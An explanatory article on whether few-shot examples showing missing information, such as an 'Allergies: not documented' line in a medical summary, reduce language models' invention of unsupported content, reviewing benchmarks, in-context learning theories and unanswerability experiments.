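# Few-shot examples and hallucination: does showing an example with missing information teach a language model to leave out what its source does not support?

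## What are few-shot examples, and what counts as unsupported content?

Given a prompt, a large language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the computation again on the longer text. The model's weights, the parameters set by training, don't change during this process. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes deployed models as having frozen parameters and, in most designs, no editable long-term memory. A user who wants a task done in a particular way and can't retrain the model has to convey that through the prompt.

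A few-shot example, or demonstration, shows the model a task rather than describing it. It pairs an input with the output the user would want for it, and it comes before the real input in the prompt. The standard terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstration, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds several. None of these prompts changes the model's weights. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces the GPT-3 paper's illustration. The zero-shot prompt is "Translate English to French", followed by "cheese" and an arrow, and the model supplies the French. The one-shot prompt inserts a line that pairs "sea otter" with "loutre de mer", and the few-shot prompt has more such pairs.

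Researchers call the model's adjustment to these examples in-context learning, though they use "learning" loosely, since the model need not acquire a new task. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the examples as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs, which the model then extends to the new input.

In the translation prompt, every English word has a French word beside it. People tend to write complete demonstrations like this, but real inputs can have gaps. A medical record, for example, may have no entry for something its summary is supposed to cover, and a model that continues the pattern may fill the gap with something plausible. An absence example is a demonstration whose source has such a gap and whose output leaves the item out or marks it as missing. The question is whether adding an absence example makes a model less likely to invent content.

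### Unsupported is not the same as false

Researchers use "hallucination", the usual word for invented content, in several senses. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a distinction between factuality and hallucination. Factuality concerns the world, so checking it takes some outside authority, while checking for hallucination takes only the output and the evidence the model was supposed to use. Here that evidence is the source, and unsupported content is any statement the source does not back, even if the statement is true.

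True but unsupported statements are easy to find. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. One article covered a contest to become a candidate for mayor of London but never gave the year of the election. One model's summary correctly gave it as 2016. The researchers presumed that the journalists' own summaries were accurate, yet 76.9% of them contained something the article did not support. In the models' summaries, over 90% of the unsupported content was wrong, even for the best system. Those systems and rates are long out of date, but the distinction between true and false unsupported content is still in use.

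Maynez and colleagues thought a summary could include true information that is missing from its source if this made the summary better, though they noted that the field had no consensus. Their rule seems reasonable for a news digest but is a poor one for a medical summary, whose reader wants to know what the record contains and will assume that every line came from it.

Unsupported content can contradict the source or add to it. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. A summary contradicts its source if it puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the document puts it in Paris. An addition would be a claim that Paris has Europe's largest rainforest, in a summary of an article about the city that doesn't mention forests.

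The technical terms for contradiction and addition are "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but papers define these terms differently, so the plain words are safer. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, uses "intrinsic" for contradiction and "extrinsic" for addition. Maynez and colleagues count any misuse of material found in the document as intrinsic, even where the document merely fails to confirm the claim. In *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), "extrinsic" means not grounded in the model's training data.

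Both kinds occur in practice. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, a 2024 study, sorted the errors that reviewers found in GPT-written summaries. Some contradicted the note, such as reporting a negative examination as positive. Others added to it. In 11 cases the model invented details of outpatient follow-up, and in 15 it filled in a redacted part of the note, once with the word "headache". An absence example is aimed at errors like these last 15, where the model fills in information missing from the source. There is less reason to expect it to help with a misread test result.

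### A record with no allergy entry

One small case can stand for the whole problem. A model receives this record:

> Woman, 58. Cough and fever for three days. Type 2 diabetes. Takes metformin. Plan: chest X-ray, review in one week.

The user asks for a summary with lines for problem, medication, allergies and plan. The record has nothing on allergies. The model could deal with that line in four ways:

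- "Allergies: penicillin."
- "Allergies: no known allergies."
- "Allergies: not documented."
- No allergy line at all.

The penicillin allergy is plainly invented, and so is "no known allergies", although it looks cautious. "No known allergies" is a negative finding, which implies that somebody asked the patient or checked earlier notes, and the record gives no sign that anyone did. The statement may well be true of this patient, which makes the invention harder to catch, because a fact-checker with access to the patient might pass it. "Not documented" is supported because it is a claim only about the record, and leaving the line out makes no claim.

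Health services treat the difference as a matter of safety. The drug allergy guideline from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS in England, requires staff to record one of three statuses: "drug allergy", "none known" or "unable to ascertain". An earlier edition of HL7's *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide*, a standard for exchanging health records, had separate codes for "No information about allergies" and "No known allergies". An older version of GP Connect, an NHS specification for sharing general-practice records, required systems to return an empty list with the note "Information not available" when a patient's record had neither allergy entries nor an explicit "No Known Allergies".

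Models can report a negative finding when the source doesn't mention the subject. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a 2026 evaluation from African primary care, found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses. In one, the model stated that there were no signs of dehydration, although the clinical note did not record hydration. The evaluators classified this as a contradiction of the documentation. Strictly, it is an addition, because the note said nothing about hydration. Comparing error categories across studies by their labels can therefore mislead.

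Whether a summary should say "not documented" or leave the line out depends on the document. The current edition of HL7's guide uses both conventions. The allergies, problems and medication sections are required and must give a reason if they are empty, while optional data elements that are empty are left out. A marker is better for allergies because a reader who finds no allergy line cannot tell whether the record lacked the information or the summariser missed it.

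A user might place these two demonstrations before the real record. In the complete example, the source contains everything the task requires. The absence example has the same layout as the real record and is missing the same information.

| | Complete example | Absence example |
|---|---|---|
| Source record | Man, 41. Ankle pain after a fall. Takes ibuprofen. Allergic to penicillin (rash). Plan: ankle X-ray. | Woman, 29. Sore throat for four days. Takes an oral contraceptive. Plan: fluids, return if worse. |
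| Desired summary | Problem: ankle pain after a fall. Medication: ibuprofen. Allergies: penicillin (rash). Plan: ankle X-ray. | Problem: sore throat, four days. Medication: oral contraceptive. Allergies: not documented. Plan: fluids, return if worse. |

A user who would rather leave out missing information than mark it as missing would delete the allergy line from the summary in the absence example. The summary could correctly include "no known allergies" if the woman's record had included those words.

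### Counting inventions and omissions

Researchers measure unsupported content by comparing each output with a reference that records what the source contains. The comparison is clearest in data extraction, where the output is a list of named fields and "null" marks a field with no value. The model has invented something if it gives a value where the reference is null, and omitted something if it gives null where the reference has a value. Omissions are especially important to check for when a prompt encourages the model to leave things out.

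Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026, both named *ExtractBench*, treat missing fields differently. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) paired 35 PDF documents with human-made references and distinguished between a field that holds a value, one that holds an explicit null, and one that is missing from the output. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) tested 14 extraction systems on 370 business documents and treated a missing field as a null.

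| Reference | Output | Ferguson and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Matching value | Correct | Correct |
| Value | Different value | Accuracy error | Miss |
| Value | Field left out | Omission | Miss |
| Value | Explicit null | Separate state, resolved by a scoring policy | Miss |
| Null | Any value | Hallucination | Miss (hallucination) |
| Null | Explicit null | States agree | Correct |
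| Null | Field left out | Separate state, resolved by a scoring policy | Correct |

Under the rules of Zhang and colleagues, "not documented" (entered as null) and leaving out the allergy line would both earn full credit, while "penicillin" and "no known allergies" would both count as hallucinations. An invented value and an omitted one lower the score equally, because each counts as a miss in both precision (the share of returned fields that are right) and recall (the share of expected fields that the system got right). The headline score combines precision and recall, so readers cannot use it to determine which error a system makes. Ferguson and colleagues separate the two errors because a hallucination may put false information into whatever uses the data next, while an omission loses true information.

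For some fields on scanned forms, Zhang and colleagues accept either "false" or null for a blank tick-box, because an empty box on such a form often means no. Free-text medical records have no such convention for allergies, so a record that doesn't mention them is not evidence that the patient has none.

Both benchmarks are relevant here for their scoring, but neither tests few-shot examples. Ferguson and colleagues use a zero-shot prompt, and Zhang and colleagues give general-purpose models a written instruction to use null for absent fields.

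Take a made-up set of 100 fields, of which the reference has a value for 80 and null for 20. The two error rates are:

- invention rate = invented values ÷ fields where the reference is null
- omission rate = omitted values ÷ fields where the reference has a value

Suppose three systems never return a wrong value for a field that has one, so that inventions and omissions are their only errors.

| | System A | System B | System C |
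|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values (of 80) | 78 | 69 | 0 |
| Omitted values (of 80) | 2 | 11 | 80 |
| Invented values (of 20) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct nulls (of 20) | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Invention rate | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Omission rate | 2.5% | 13.75% | 100% |
| All fields correct | 88% | 88% | 20% |

Systems A and B get the same share of fields right, but A fills half of all gaps with invented values, while B fills one in twenty. System C never invents a value because it returns null for every field. A prompt change that turned A into B would be a large gain for a user worried about invented values. A change that turned B into C would look like a further gain if we measured only how often the system invents values.

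The rate of invention also depends on the denominator. System A invented ten values, which is 50% of the gaps, 10% of all fields, or about 11% of the 88 values it returned. If researchers divide by all fields, almost any system will have a low rate on a test set with few gaps.

Question answering has the same two errors under other names. A model can abstain, or decline to answer, for instance by replying "unanswerable". In their abstention survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define an over-conservativeness score as the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. This score corresponds to the omission rate above. Their rate of failing to abstain is broader than the invention rate because it also counts wrong answers to answerable questions. They conclude that no single metric captures performance and advise reporting several.

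In two studies of clinical text, omissions were more common than hallucinations, so the hallucination rate alone would leave out most of these errors. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, a 2026 review, lists a study by Grolleau and colleagues in which 2 of 100 summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro contained hallucinations and 25 had omissions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 annotated sentences, which found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The two hallucination rates shouldn't be used as a ranking, because the first is based on summaries and the second on sentences.

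Ordinary prose is harder to score than a list of fields because it has no nulls. Annotators must instead mark the stretches of text that the source does not support, and they disagree about which ones those are. Maynez and colleagues asked three annotators about each summary and counted it as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common. To score omissions, someone must first decide what the text should have contained. Studies of long reports often skip that step, so their figures cannot show whether a model has learned to leave out what the source does not support or has just started writing less.

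## How could an example teach a model to leave something out?

After seeing an example with missing information, a model may write "not documented" because it has inferred a rule about evidence, or because the example made that phrase more likely regardless of what the record contains. Both explanations come from general accounts of in-context learning. In the rule-inference account, examples help the model identify its task. In the output-frequency account, they change which outputs the model tends to produce and how it formats them.

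Both accounts predict that a model will invent less after seeing an example with missing information. They differ on what complete examples do, and on whether the model will still report an allergy when the record lists one.

### Inferring a rule

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from the idea that a language model in training can better predict the next word of a document if it works out what kind of document it is. Wikipedia biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A prompt made of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" is an odd document, but GPT-3 picks up the common pattern and gives "Polish" the highest probability.

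Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern a concept, though for a prompt "rule" is close enough. The model never has to settle on one rule. Its prediction averages over all of them, with more weight on the rules that fit the prompt:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | rule, prompt) × P(rule | prompt), summed over the rules

The weights follow Bayes' theorem. Each rule's weight is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the examples under that rule (the likelihood), rescaled so that the weights add up to one.

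Suppose the medical summary has only two candidate rules, "fill every field" with a prior of 0.7 and "fill only supported fields" with a prior of 0.3. These numbers are made up, but a model that has mostly seen completed forms might well lean that way. Now add the complete example from earlier, the man with ankle pain and a penicillin allergy. Both rules lead to the same summary, so both give it the same likelihood, say 0.95:

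0.3 × 0.95 ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.3

The example changes nothing, and twenty more like it would change nothing either. An absence example is different. A writer who fills every field would hardly ever put "not documented", so give that a likelihood of 0.02, against 0.95 for a writer who fills only supported fields:

0.3 × 0.95 ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.285 ÷ 0.299 ≈ 0.95

To calculate from this how often the model would invent an allergy status for a new record with no allergy entry, assume it does so 98% of the time under the first rule and 5% of the time under the second.

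| Examples in the prompt | Probability of "fill only supported fields" | Chance of an invented allergy status |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 70% |
| Any number of complete examples | 0.30 | 70% |
| One absence example | 0.95 | 9% |
| Two absence examples | 0.999 | 5% |

The size of the drop depends heavily on the assumptions. With a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.3, one absence example would raise the probability only to 0.32. The likelihood of 0.02 may also be too low, because a model might treat "not documented" as another way of filling a field. If "fill every field" produced the phrase 30% of the time, the same example would raise a prior of 0.3 only to 0.58.

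Xie and colleagues proved that a model of this kind ends up with the right rule, given enough examples, if the examples separate that rule from its rivals. Their condition is:

Σ KL(right rule ‖ rival) > ε(start) + ε(delimiter), summed over the tokens of one example

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much two sets of predictions differ. The ε terms account for the noise from placing unrelated examples one after another, which is rare in real documents. When the record is complete, the left side is about zero for the two allergy rules.

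Such a tie need not matter much in their theory, because rules that fit the examples equally well give similar outputs when the new input comes from the same distribution as the examples. A user who supplies only complete examples and then a record with a gap breaks that assumption, and the two rules give opposite outputs on that record.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. In-context learning failed when the prompts followed concepts that the training text lacked. If large models behave the same way, an example with missing information can prompt a model to mark gaps if it learned to do so in training, but can't teach it to do so for the first time. This limit seems minor for medical records, since phrases such as "not documented"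 are common in clinical writing. It could matter more for a house style that marks gaps in an unusual way.

Researchers disagree about whether large models do Bayesian inference. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, lists several later studies that built on the idea, including one in which transformers (the design behind most language models) closely imitated a Bayesian predictor. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate a requirement of Bayesian inference. When a Bayesian predictor updates on imagined data drawn from its own forecast, the forecast should stay the same on average. So the 0.95 above is best read as an illustration. The point about complete examples does not depend on exact Bayesian arithmetic, because an example that fits two rules equally well gives no reason to prefer either.

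### Shifting the frequency of outputs

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues report an experiment that seems at first to be evidence against rule inference. They gave language models 16 examples of a classification or multiple-choice task, then replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". If the models had been learning which answer goes with which input, their accuracy should have dropped sharply. Across 26 datasets, it dropped by only 0 to 5 percentage points for most models.

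Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the answers with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to generate the answer itself. When the researchers stopped pairing inputs with answers, the models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to lay them out.

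This is compatible with rule inference. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the inputs also carry evidence, so a model could recognise sentiment analysis from a few film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", even with the labels shuffled. Learning when to write "not documented" is harder, because the phrase is right only for a record that lacks the information. A model would have to learn this from how inputs are paired with outputs, which these models largely ignored.

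The result has limits. Min and colleagues didn't test free-text generation, and their largest model was the original GPT-3. Even in their tests, one model lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases when the labels were random.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured the answer that was most common among a prompt's examples (majority-label bias) and the answers nearest the end (recency bias). When a prompt showed three positive reviews and then one negative review, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. With a single example, the model often repeated that example's label. On one topic-classification dataset, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

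Open-ended answers showed the same biases. Zhao and colleagues gave the small GPT-3 four completed facts and asked it to complete a fifth, such as where someone was born. In 50.2% of cases it repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. It overused the last of the four answers the most.

This suggests that a complete example can do harm when the record has no allergy entry. The ankle-pain summary has "penicillin" after "Allergies:", and the model may copy it into the new summary. An example with missing information gives the model "not documented" to copy instead. The same tendency to copy makes invented content in a faulty example risky.

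Researchers who study the internals of language models have described a component, called an induction head, that could do this copying. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely. At "Allergies:" in the new summary, an induction head would make the words that followed "Allergies:" in the example more likely, whether those were "penicillin" or "not documented". Zhao and colleagues established that copying happened, but they looked only at outputs, so they did not identify the component responsible.

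They also measured the bias by putting "N/A" where the film review should go, and GPT-3 still gave a positive label a 61.8% probability. Correcting for biases measured this way improved average accuracy by up to 30 points. Similarly, a user could run the summary prompt on an empty record to see which allergy status the examples have made most likely.

The two accounts make different predictions for four kinds of prompt.

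| Prompt | Rule inference | Output frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Complete examples only | About as much invention as with no examples | More invention than with no examples |
| One absence example | Less invention; the model still reports recorded allergies if it infers the intended rule | Less invention, but the model also drops some recorded allergies |
| Several complete examples, with an absence example last | Position makes little difference | Stronger effect than with the absence example first |
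| "Not documented" paired with a record that does list an allergy | Misleads the model | Reduces invention about as well as a genuine absence example |

The prediction about position is the weakest test. Ideal Bayesian inference over independent examples would ignore their order, but the accuracy of the small models that Xie and colleagues trained differed by 10 to 40% between orderings of the same four examples. The mismatched pairing would better distinguish between the accounts, because it keeps the words and format of an absence example but removes the reason for the omission. Slobodkin and colleagues' results on unanswerable questions provide another test.

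Both accounts could be partly right. A model might infer that it should mark missing information, yet use the marker too often because it has just seen it in the example.

### What a single absence example leaves open

Even a model that infers rules perfectly could infer the wrong one. The earlier absence example, about the woman with a sore throat, fits the rules "fill only supported fields" and "always write 'not documented' for allergies" equally well. If the example's summary had no allergy line, the wrong rule would be "never mention allergies".

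We can add this rival to the calculation with a prior of 0.05 and reduce the prior of the intended rule to 0.25. The absence example has a likelihood of 0.95 under the rival, the same as under the intended rule. The complete example has a likelihood of only 0.02 under the rival, because that summary names an allergy.

| Rule | No examples | Absence example | Absence and complete examples |
|---|---|---|---|
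| Fill every field | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Fill only supported fields | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Always write "not documented" for allergies | 0.05 | 0.16 | under 0.01 |

The absence example alone makes both the intended rule and its rival more probable, but the intended rule is still five times as probable as the rival, as it was at the start. A model following the rival would fail to report a real penicillin allergy. Adding the complete example, which had no effect by itself, almost eliminates the rival. On the rule-inference account, then, the two kinds of example work best together.

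A pair of examples can still fit rules the user didn't intend. In the two examples, the patient with a recorded allergy is a man with an injury, and the patient without one is a woman with an infection, so a model could in principle tie the allergy line to sex or diagnosis. A user can rule out these readings by showing the same record twice, once with the allergy sentence and once without it.

The model could also learn too little. Both examples fit a rule of writing "not documented" for missing allergies while still inventing missing medication. More examples with gaps in other fields would count against that rule. If the output-frequency account is right, an example with missing information would make "not documented" more common without teaching the model which records call for it. The proportion of each kind of example would then matter more than the contrast between them.

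### Can the model notice the gap?

All of this assumes that the model can distinguish a record that mentions allergies from one that doesn't. Transformers process text through attention, which compares the current position with earlier tokens and takes information from those that match. A missing allergy entry may therefore be hard to detect, because there is no token to match.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can spot deletions. It removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes, then gave the model both the original and the shortened version and asked it to list what was missing. A short computer program could do this perfectly. Models were scored by F1, which penalises both failing to list a missing item and listing one that was not removed.

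The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%. GPT-4o averaged 42.0%, and Mixtral-8x7B 14.7%. Models handled added foreign lines far better than deleted lines, and the three tested on additions scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may struggle with a record that has only one gap.

Fu and colleagues then marked each deletion with a placeholder, the words "missing line" in angle brackets.

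| Model | Average F1, unmarked deletions | Average F1, marked deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |

The average gain is about 18 percentage points, which the researchers report as a relative improvement of 41.9%. A row of underscores also helped, but less. The researchers conclude that attention handles gaps poorly because a gap contains nothing to attend to. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since a placeholder also shows the model where to look, which makes the task easier for any reader.

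Attention can encode the absence of some tokens. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, a 2025 paper, describes "absence rules", in which one token activates a feature unless a second token is present to draw attention away and suppress it. In one case the second token was "twitter", so the active feature implicitly encoded that "twitter" had not appeared. A model could in principle track the absence of allergy information in the same way. This works for a particular thing whose presence would have made a difference, which is narrower than a general ability to notice that something is missing.

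The AbsenceBench scores are already old, and the top four models on the leaderboard on its website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, are all from Fu and colleagues' original test. But newer models also fall well short on the deletion task. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, ran it on legal contracts, code and maths problems with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and found that scores were still far from perfect. GPT-5.2 scored highest in most settings.

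Unlike a model tested on AbsenceBench, a summariser has no complete original to compare the record against. It may have a list of required lines, though, and that could help more than it seems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied models that check clinical notes against the transcript of a consultation. They built pairs of notes that differed by one error and recorded how often the checking model scored the flawed note lower, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

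Rewording the instructions did not produce usable detection of omissions. It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, because the model then answers a closed question about each fact instead of the open question "is anything missing?" Even then, the better of two methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes.

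Fox and colleagues tested checking notes, not writing them, so the parallel with summarising is indirect. Still, if a prompt requires an allergy line, the model has to determine whether the record mentions allergies, and an absence example with "Allergies: not documented" shows a case where the answer is no. A prompt for a free-form report lists no such items, so the model would have to identify allergies as a relevant topic before it could detect that they were missing. If detecting gaps is the main obstacle, absence examples should help more with fixed fields than with free prose.

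A missing item is also harder to notice when it is normally there. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests nine recent models that read images on pictures edited to remove an essential part of an object. On average, the models correctly reported the part as not visible in 50.6% of the edited pictures. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so in 70.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol was right on 99.8% of intact pictures and 46.9% of edited ones. Depending on the model, 20.6% to 57.1% of answers on the edited pictures reported the removed part as visible. This error resembles inventing an allergy status because summaries usually have one, although the benchmark uses images and its main test doesn't concern few-shot examples.

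Little evidence exists on whether examples help a model notice that information is missing. Fu and colleagues tried none, because long prompts were too expensive. Tong and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash three worked examples of finding deleted lines in text with stray spaces inside its words. The examples made no significant difference in most conditions and lowered the score in several. The stray spaces may explain this result, since Tong and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to how the model splits such text into tokens. Their examples also taught the model to list deletions, whereas an absence example shows it what to write when a requested item is missing. A model could learn what to write and still fill a gap that it didn't detect.

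## Does an example with no answer teach a model to say that there is none?

For question answering, the evidence mostly points to yes. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) put two answerable examples in a prompt, then replaced one with an unanswerable example. Three models became better at declining unanswerable questions on all three datasets, although one of the nine gains was too small to be sure of. A one-sentence instruction worked better than the unanswerable example in every case.

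The simplest absence example is an unanswerable question paired with the reply "unanswerable". The question names the missing item, so the model only has to answer or abstain. That makes the effect easier to measure than in a summary, and probably easier to produce. The main experiments, from 2023, used models that are long out of date. They are useful as history, but we can't use their figures to estimate how often a current model would abstain.

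### Early prompts for nonsense questions

*Open AI Examples* reproduces one of OpenAI's early sample prompts for GPT-3, which told the model to reply "Unknown" to nonsense, trickery and questions with no clear answer. The prompt included the example question "What is the square root of banana?" with the answer "Unknown".

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, an undated write-up, describes a larger informal test. The tester wrote a prompt with an instruction and 13 examples, five of them nonsense questions answered "yo be real". Without such a prompt, GPT-3 had said that the sun has one eye. After one correction to the prompt, GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to 14 of 15 new nonsense questions and treated 29 of 36 sensible questions as sensible.

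The correction shows a model picking up an unintended rule. GPT-3 had replied "yo be real" to "How does a computer hard drive work?", and the tester noticed that both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions fixed the error. Other errors of this kind remained. One nonsense example mentioned rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 then rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" It also rejected five of ten sensible questions whose answers it couldn't know, such as a request for someone's email password.

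Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, tried to get GPT-3 to distinguish questions with unknown answers from nonsense questions. He gave it examples of both, answering the first kind with "I don't know" and the second with "yo be real". On a very small sample, GPT-3 did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

All these prompts combined examples with an instruction, so they can't show which of the two mattered. A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a forum post about such prompts, objected that a prompt could make the model abstain far more often without making it any better at telling nonsense from sense. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model might start with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a question is nonsense. A prompt that announces nonsense questions might raise this to 1 in 3. By Bayes' theorem, getting from 1 in 3 to 80% confidence takes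 a cue that is 8 times as common in nonsense questions as in sensible ones. Getting there from 1 in 10,000 takes a cue about 40,000 times as common.

A test that rewards abstention can hide this. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3 questions that invite common misconceptions, and counted "No comment" as a truthful answer. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, 58% of its answers were true, but only 21% were both true and informative. Changing the prompt significantly affected the share of true answers, but not the share that were both true and informative. The study compared whole prompts, so its result is only indirect evidence about examples, but it shows why a test of absence examples should include questions that have answers.

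### Two examples, with and without a hint

Slobodkin and colleagues included both kinds of question. Their three models were Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion), all of which had extra training in following instructions. Each model received a passage and a question from one of three datasets:

- **SQuAD 2.0** has questions about a single paragraph, and about half of those in the test had no answer there.
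- **Natural Questions (NQ)** has queries that people typed into Google. To make a query unanswerable, the researchers paired it with a similar paragraph from the same article that annotators had not marked as containing the answer.
- **MuSiQue** has questions that require facts from several paragraphs. In the unanswerable ones, a related paragraph stood in for at least one that the model needed.

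The unanswerable questions look as if the passage might answer them. In one example, the passage gives the highest known number of genes in any species, about 60,000, but the question is about the highest known number of species. The desired reply is "unanswerable".

The regular prompt had two complete examples. The "hint" prompt replaced one of them with an absence example and added an instruction to reply "unanswerable" ("N/A" for MuSiQue) if the passage didn't answer the question. The researchers also ran both prompts without examples. They repeated each few-shot test with three sets of examples and averaged the results.

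The score covers only the decision to answer or abstain, not whether the answers were right. It is F1, as on AbsenceBench, with "unanswerable" as the target, so a model that answers almost everything scores close to zero.

| Model | Dataset | No examples, no hint | No examples, instruction | Two complete examples | Absence example and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | SQuAD | 37.3 | 91.5 | 52.6 | 91.2 |
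| Flan-T5 | NQ | 5.7 | 85.6 | 8.6 | 85.8 |
| Flan-T5 | MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Flan-UL2 | SQuAD | 46.3 | 92.3 | 67.7 | 92.5 |
| Flan-UL2 | NQ | 13.8 | 83.9 | 20.6 | 83.7 |
| Flan-UL2 | MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 14.5 | 72.1 |
| OPT-IML | SQuAD | 43.9 | 85.4 | 10.0 | 79.3 |
| OPT-IML | NQ | 21.8 | 85.3 | 11.1 | 85.0 |
| OPT-IML | MuSiQue | 17.1 | 54.1 | 4.9 | 27.5 |

The hint raised every score, usually by a lot. But a system that replied "unanswerable" to every question would score about 67 on SQuAD, 82 on NQ and 57 on MuSiQue, because unanswerable questions made up 50%, 69% and 40% of the test sets. The models' scores of around 85 on NQ are only slightly better than that. Their scores above 90 on SQuAD are much stronger evidence that they could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

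The two complete examples lowered OPT-IML's score on all three datasets, from 43.9 to 10.0 on SQuAD, but raised the scores of both Flan models on every dataset. The output-frequency account predicts the drop, since both examples have ordinary answers, but neither it nor rule inference predicts the gains. Flan-T5's gain on SQuAD is uncertain, because its score had a standard deviation of 11.7 points across the three sets of examples. Differences in training may explain why the models responded differently.

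These results alone can't show that the absence example had any effect, because the hint prompt also contained the instruction. With the instruction and no examples, Flan-T5 scored 91.5 on SQuAD, slightly above its score with the full hint prompt. OPT-IML scored 85.4 with the instruction alone and 79.3 with the full hint prompt.

### Separating the example from the instruction

In an appendix, Slobodkin and colleagues tested the two parts of the hint separately. One prompt kept the ordinary instruction and replaced one complete example with an absence example. Another kept both complete examples and added the instruction to abstain. (In the appendix text, they describe the first prompt as having "special instructions", apparently by mistake, since they label it in the results as having the hint only in the examples.) The gains in brackets are relative to a prompt with two complete examples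 and no hint.

| Model | Dataset | Absence example only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | SQuAD | 88.7 (+36.1) | 91.1 (+38.5) | 91.2 (+38.6) |
| Flan-T5 | NQ | 81.9 (+73.3) | 85.0 (+76.4) | 85.8 (+77.2) |
| Flan-T5 | MuSiQue | 51.3 (+37.7) | 74.2 (+60.6) | 75.4 (+61.8) |
| Flan-UL2 | SQuAD | 92.0 (+24.3) | 92.3 (+24.6) | 92.5 (+24.8) |
| Flan-UL2 | NQ | 79.7 (+59.1) | 82.3 (+61.7) | 83.7 (+63.1) |
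| Flan-UL2 | MuSiQue | 59.0 (+44.5) | 71.3 (+56.8) | 72.1 (+57.6) |
| OPT-IML | SQuAD | 58.1 (+48.1) | 75.0 (+65.0) | 79.3 (+69.3) |
| OPT-IML | NQ | 61.0 (+49.9) | 81.9 (+70.8) | 85.0 (+73.9) |
| OPT-IML | MuSiQue | 8.4 (+3.5) | 14.1 (+9.2) | 27.5 (+22.6) |

The "absence example only" column gives a direct test of the question because only the kind of example changes, while the number of examples and the instruction stay the same. In eight of the nine cases, the score rose by 24 to 73 points. The exception is OPT-IML on MuSiQue, where the gain of 3.5 points is smaller than the variation between sets of examples.

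Part of the gain could come from wording. The absence example gives the model a word for abstaining, and the researchers counted a reply as an abstention only if it matched a list of phrases such as "N/A", "I don't know" and "unanswerable". A reply such as "the passage gives no date" would have counted as an answer. But they compiled the list after reading the models' replies, so they probably missed few abstentions.

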